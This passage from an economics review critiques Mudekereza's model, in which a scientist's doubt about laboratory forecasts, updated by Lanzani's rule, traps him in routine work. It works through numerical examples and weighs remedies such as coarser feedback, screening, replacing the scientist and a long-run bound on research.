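Even if the optimistic model is exactly right, so that research succeeds half the time, a first success raises λ to 2.77 when γ = 0.25. A single observation always fits a model tailored to it better than a model that allowed for both outcomes. The rise in λ therefore reflects the small sample and is not evidence of an error.

More observations would remove the effect. If six of ten research trials succeed, the relative entropy from the optimistic model is 0.020 and λ is 0.08. With nine successes, λ is 1.47, still below the threshold. Stopping the scientist would take ten successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in a thousand if the optimistic model is correct.

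Lanzani's arguments for the rule do not cover this use of it. Safety and consistency are properties of long-run averages. The axiom behind the sophisticated type also concerns the long run, since it requires similar preferences after long histories with similar frequencies. If the scientist divided by γ(t + 20) instead of γt, his λ would have the same long-run limit, but it would be 0.13 after one success and there would be no trap. The safety and consistency theorem also excludes problems like this one, in which a person learns about one action only by taking it. Lanzani reports an extension that restores consistency in such problems for sufficiently patient agents, but consistency is still a long-run property.

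The rule is also sensitive to models with very little weight, because LLR_t uses the best-fitting structured model whatever its weight. If the head adds a third forecast, in which research succeeds 999 times in 1,000, and gives it a weight of 0.001, λ after one success falls from 2.77 to 0.004. The weights after the success barely change, but the trap disappears. A scientist with real doubts about the chemistry would not lose them because of this addition.

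Mudekereza's own illustration uses LK-99, a material that researchers announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. In this version, a scientist gets an early success, investigates it, and finds that an impurity produced the result. What he learned about the cause gives him good reason to distrust the forecasts, but the two-outcome model records only that the experiment succeeded. It would give him the same λ if the mechanism had worked as planned, and a λ near zero if success had been forecast as nearly certain and an impurity had produced it. A model with separate outcomes for "success as predicted" and "success by another route" would fit the story much better.

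After an early failure, by contrast, λ stays near zero, because failure was nearly certain under the pessimistic model. Mudekereza concludes that the head can still induce research. In this example, the head can do so only by paying for failure. The weight on the optimistic model drops to 0.48 and the mean success rate of research to 0.24, below the 0.3 from routine work, so any bonus for success favours routine work. A bonus of about 3.4 utils for a second failure would make research attractive, but it would also give the scientist a reason to fail on purpose, an option the basic model leaves out.

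The long-run version of the trap has a better foundation. If the scientist keeps doing research, λ approaches D/γ, where D is the relative entropy of the true distribution from the closest structured model. If that model is right, D is zero and the doubt disappears, so a lasting trap requires misspecification. Mudekereza presents the two-period trap as an early sign of the long-run one, but a scientist can fall into the two-period trap even when the laboratory's forecast is perfect.

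### Three ways out

Mudekereza's first remedy is coarser feedback. The head reports every success as favourable, but also reports a fraction r of failures as favourable. A favourable report is then less surprising than a success, and λ after one is

−(1/γ) log [ r + (1 − r)θ ]

With γ = 0.25, this falls to the threshold of 1.68 when r is about 0.31, so the head must misreport about 31 per cent of failures.

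But reaching that threshold is not enough, because misreporting failures also makes a favourable report weaker evidence for the optimistic model. After such a report, the weight on that model is 0.80 instead of nearly 1, and a bonus for success can still create an advantage of at most 0.12. For the bonus to work, the head would have to misreport about 72 per cent of failures. Mudekereza proves that any fixed r above zero restores incentives if the pessimistic rate is low enough, but the proof relies on paying for failure. In many laboratories the remedy would be impossible anyway, because the scientist runs the experiment and sees the result.

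The second remedy is to screen scientists when hiring them. The head offers a routine track and a research track, and on the research track, pay after an early success depends on the next result. That pay is worth more to a scientist with a larger γ, whose λ rises less. With a bonus of 1.13 utils, continuing after a success is worth 0.26 utils to a scientist with γ = 1 but only 0.12 to one with γ = 0.25, who would switch to routine work. Mudekereza shows that everyone above some cutoff prefers the research track, provided that each track induces its intended first-period action for every type. In the example, the cutoff must be at least 0.41. However, the head also selects the scientists who would react least if the forecasts were wrong.

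She could instead replace the scientist after a success. The newcomer learns of the success and updates the weights but keeps his original λ, so he will do the research if that λ is low enough. Mudekereza suggests this could explain Noam Wasserman's 2003 finding that founders of internet firms became much more likely to lose the post of chief executive after reaching critical milestones. It is hard to see why the newcomer would use the success to update his weights but not his doubt. If he applied Lanzani's rule to the same history, he would reach the same λ as the person he replaced. Replacing the scientist makes more sense in the LK-99 story, where the newcomer may not know about the impurity, but then it works by keeping him ignorant. Firms also have more ordinary reasons to replace founders, such as a need for different skills.

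### A limit on research in the long run

With an infinite horizon, Mudekereza finds an upper bound on how often the scientist can do research. Let α be the share of periods he spends on it. Each period of research adds D to the log-likelihood ratio on average, while routine work, whose odds are known, adds almost nothing in the long run. Since the rule divides by all periods, λ approaches αD/γ. If the optimistic model is the closest one, research remains possible only while λ is at most λ*, so

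α ≤ γλ*/D

The full theorem assumes bounded contracts and a unique closest model. When the right-hand side is below one, the scientist has to alternate between research and routine work. The head can raise the limit by improving the forecasts, hiring people with a larger γ, or choosing research whose results differ more clearly from those of routine work.

In the example, γλ* = 0.25 × 1.68 = 0.42, so the limit matters only if D exceeds 0.42, which is a very large error. For a project that does better than the optimistic forecast of 0.5, the true success rate would have to be above 0.92. If research always succeeded, D would be 0.693, and the scientist could spend at most 61 per cent of his time on it. The theory thus restricts research most when research goes far better than anyone predicted. For a more sensitive scientist, with γ = 0.05, the limit would matter once the true success rate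 was just above 0.7.

The alternation comes from averaging the evidence over all periods. Routine work lowers λ because its results match a forecast that nobody doubted, which makes the scientist more willing to trust the forecasts for research. But he learns nothing from routine results about the chemistry of a new compound. If he divided the evidence from research by the number of research periods alone, λ would approach D/γ however much routine work he did in between. With D above 0.42, he would eventually give up research permanently. The central bank's cycles depend on the same averaging, which is easier to defend when one economic model has to account for the results of both policies.

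### When the scientist doubts the weights too

A scientist at a new firm may have no reason to trust its records. Mudekereza argues that doubt about the weights would make the trap worse, which is right for given weights and a given λ. Letting the adversary change the weights on the research models can only lower the value of research. Routine work has just one model, so its value stays the same. The incentive capacity therefore cannot rise. After an early success the effect is small, because the optimistic model already has nearly all the weight.

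How such a person should update is less clear. Mudekereza reports that Maccheroni and co-authors studied optimal updating in 2025 for a criterion with doubt about both the weights and the models. Their results are for static settings, though they discuss possible extensions. According to Mudekereza, finding a recursive form of the criterion for repeated decisions with learning is still an open problem. For someone who doubts only the weights, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* identifies a rule that reweights Bayes' rule and keeps smooth ambiguity preferences dynamically consistent, the only such rule in a large class.

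One natural approach lets the adversary change the current weights at each date, at a penalty, and keeps Bayes' rule between dates. Hansen and Miao build recursive preferences with separate doubts of this kind. The bet on the second of two trials shows how the balance between the doubts affects the scientist's attitude to information. As before, λ = 2, and λ_µ is his distrust of the weights.

| λ_µ | Value if he does not see the first result | Value if he sees it |
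|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.342 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.174 |

When he distrusts the models and the weights equally, only the mean model matters, and seeing the result makes no difference. If he distrusts the models more than the weights, he would rather not see it, because each result replaces weights he trusts with weights that depend on likelihoods he doubts. If he distrusts the weights more, he wants to see the result even though he has no decision to base on it.
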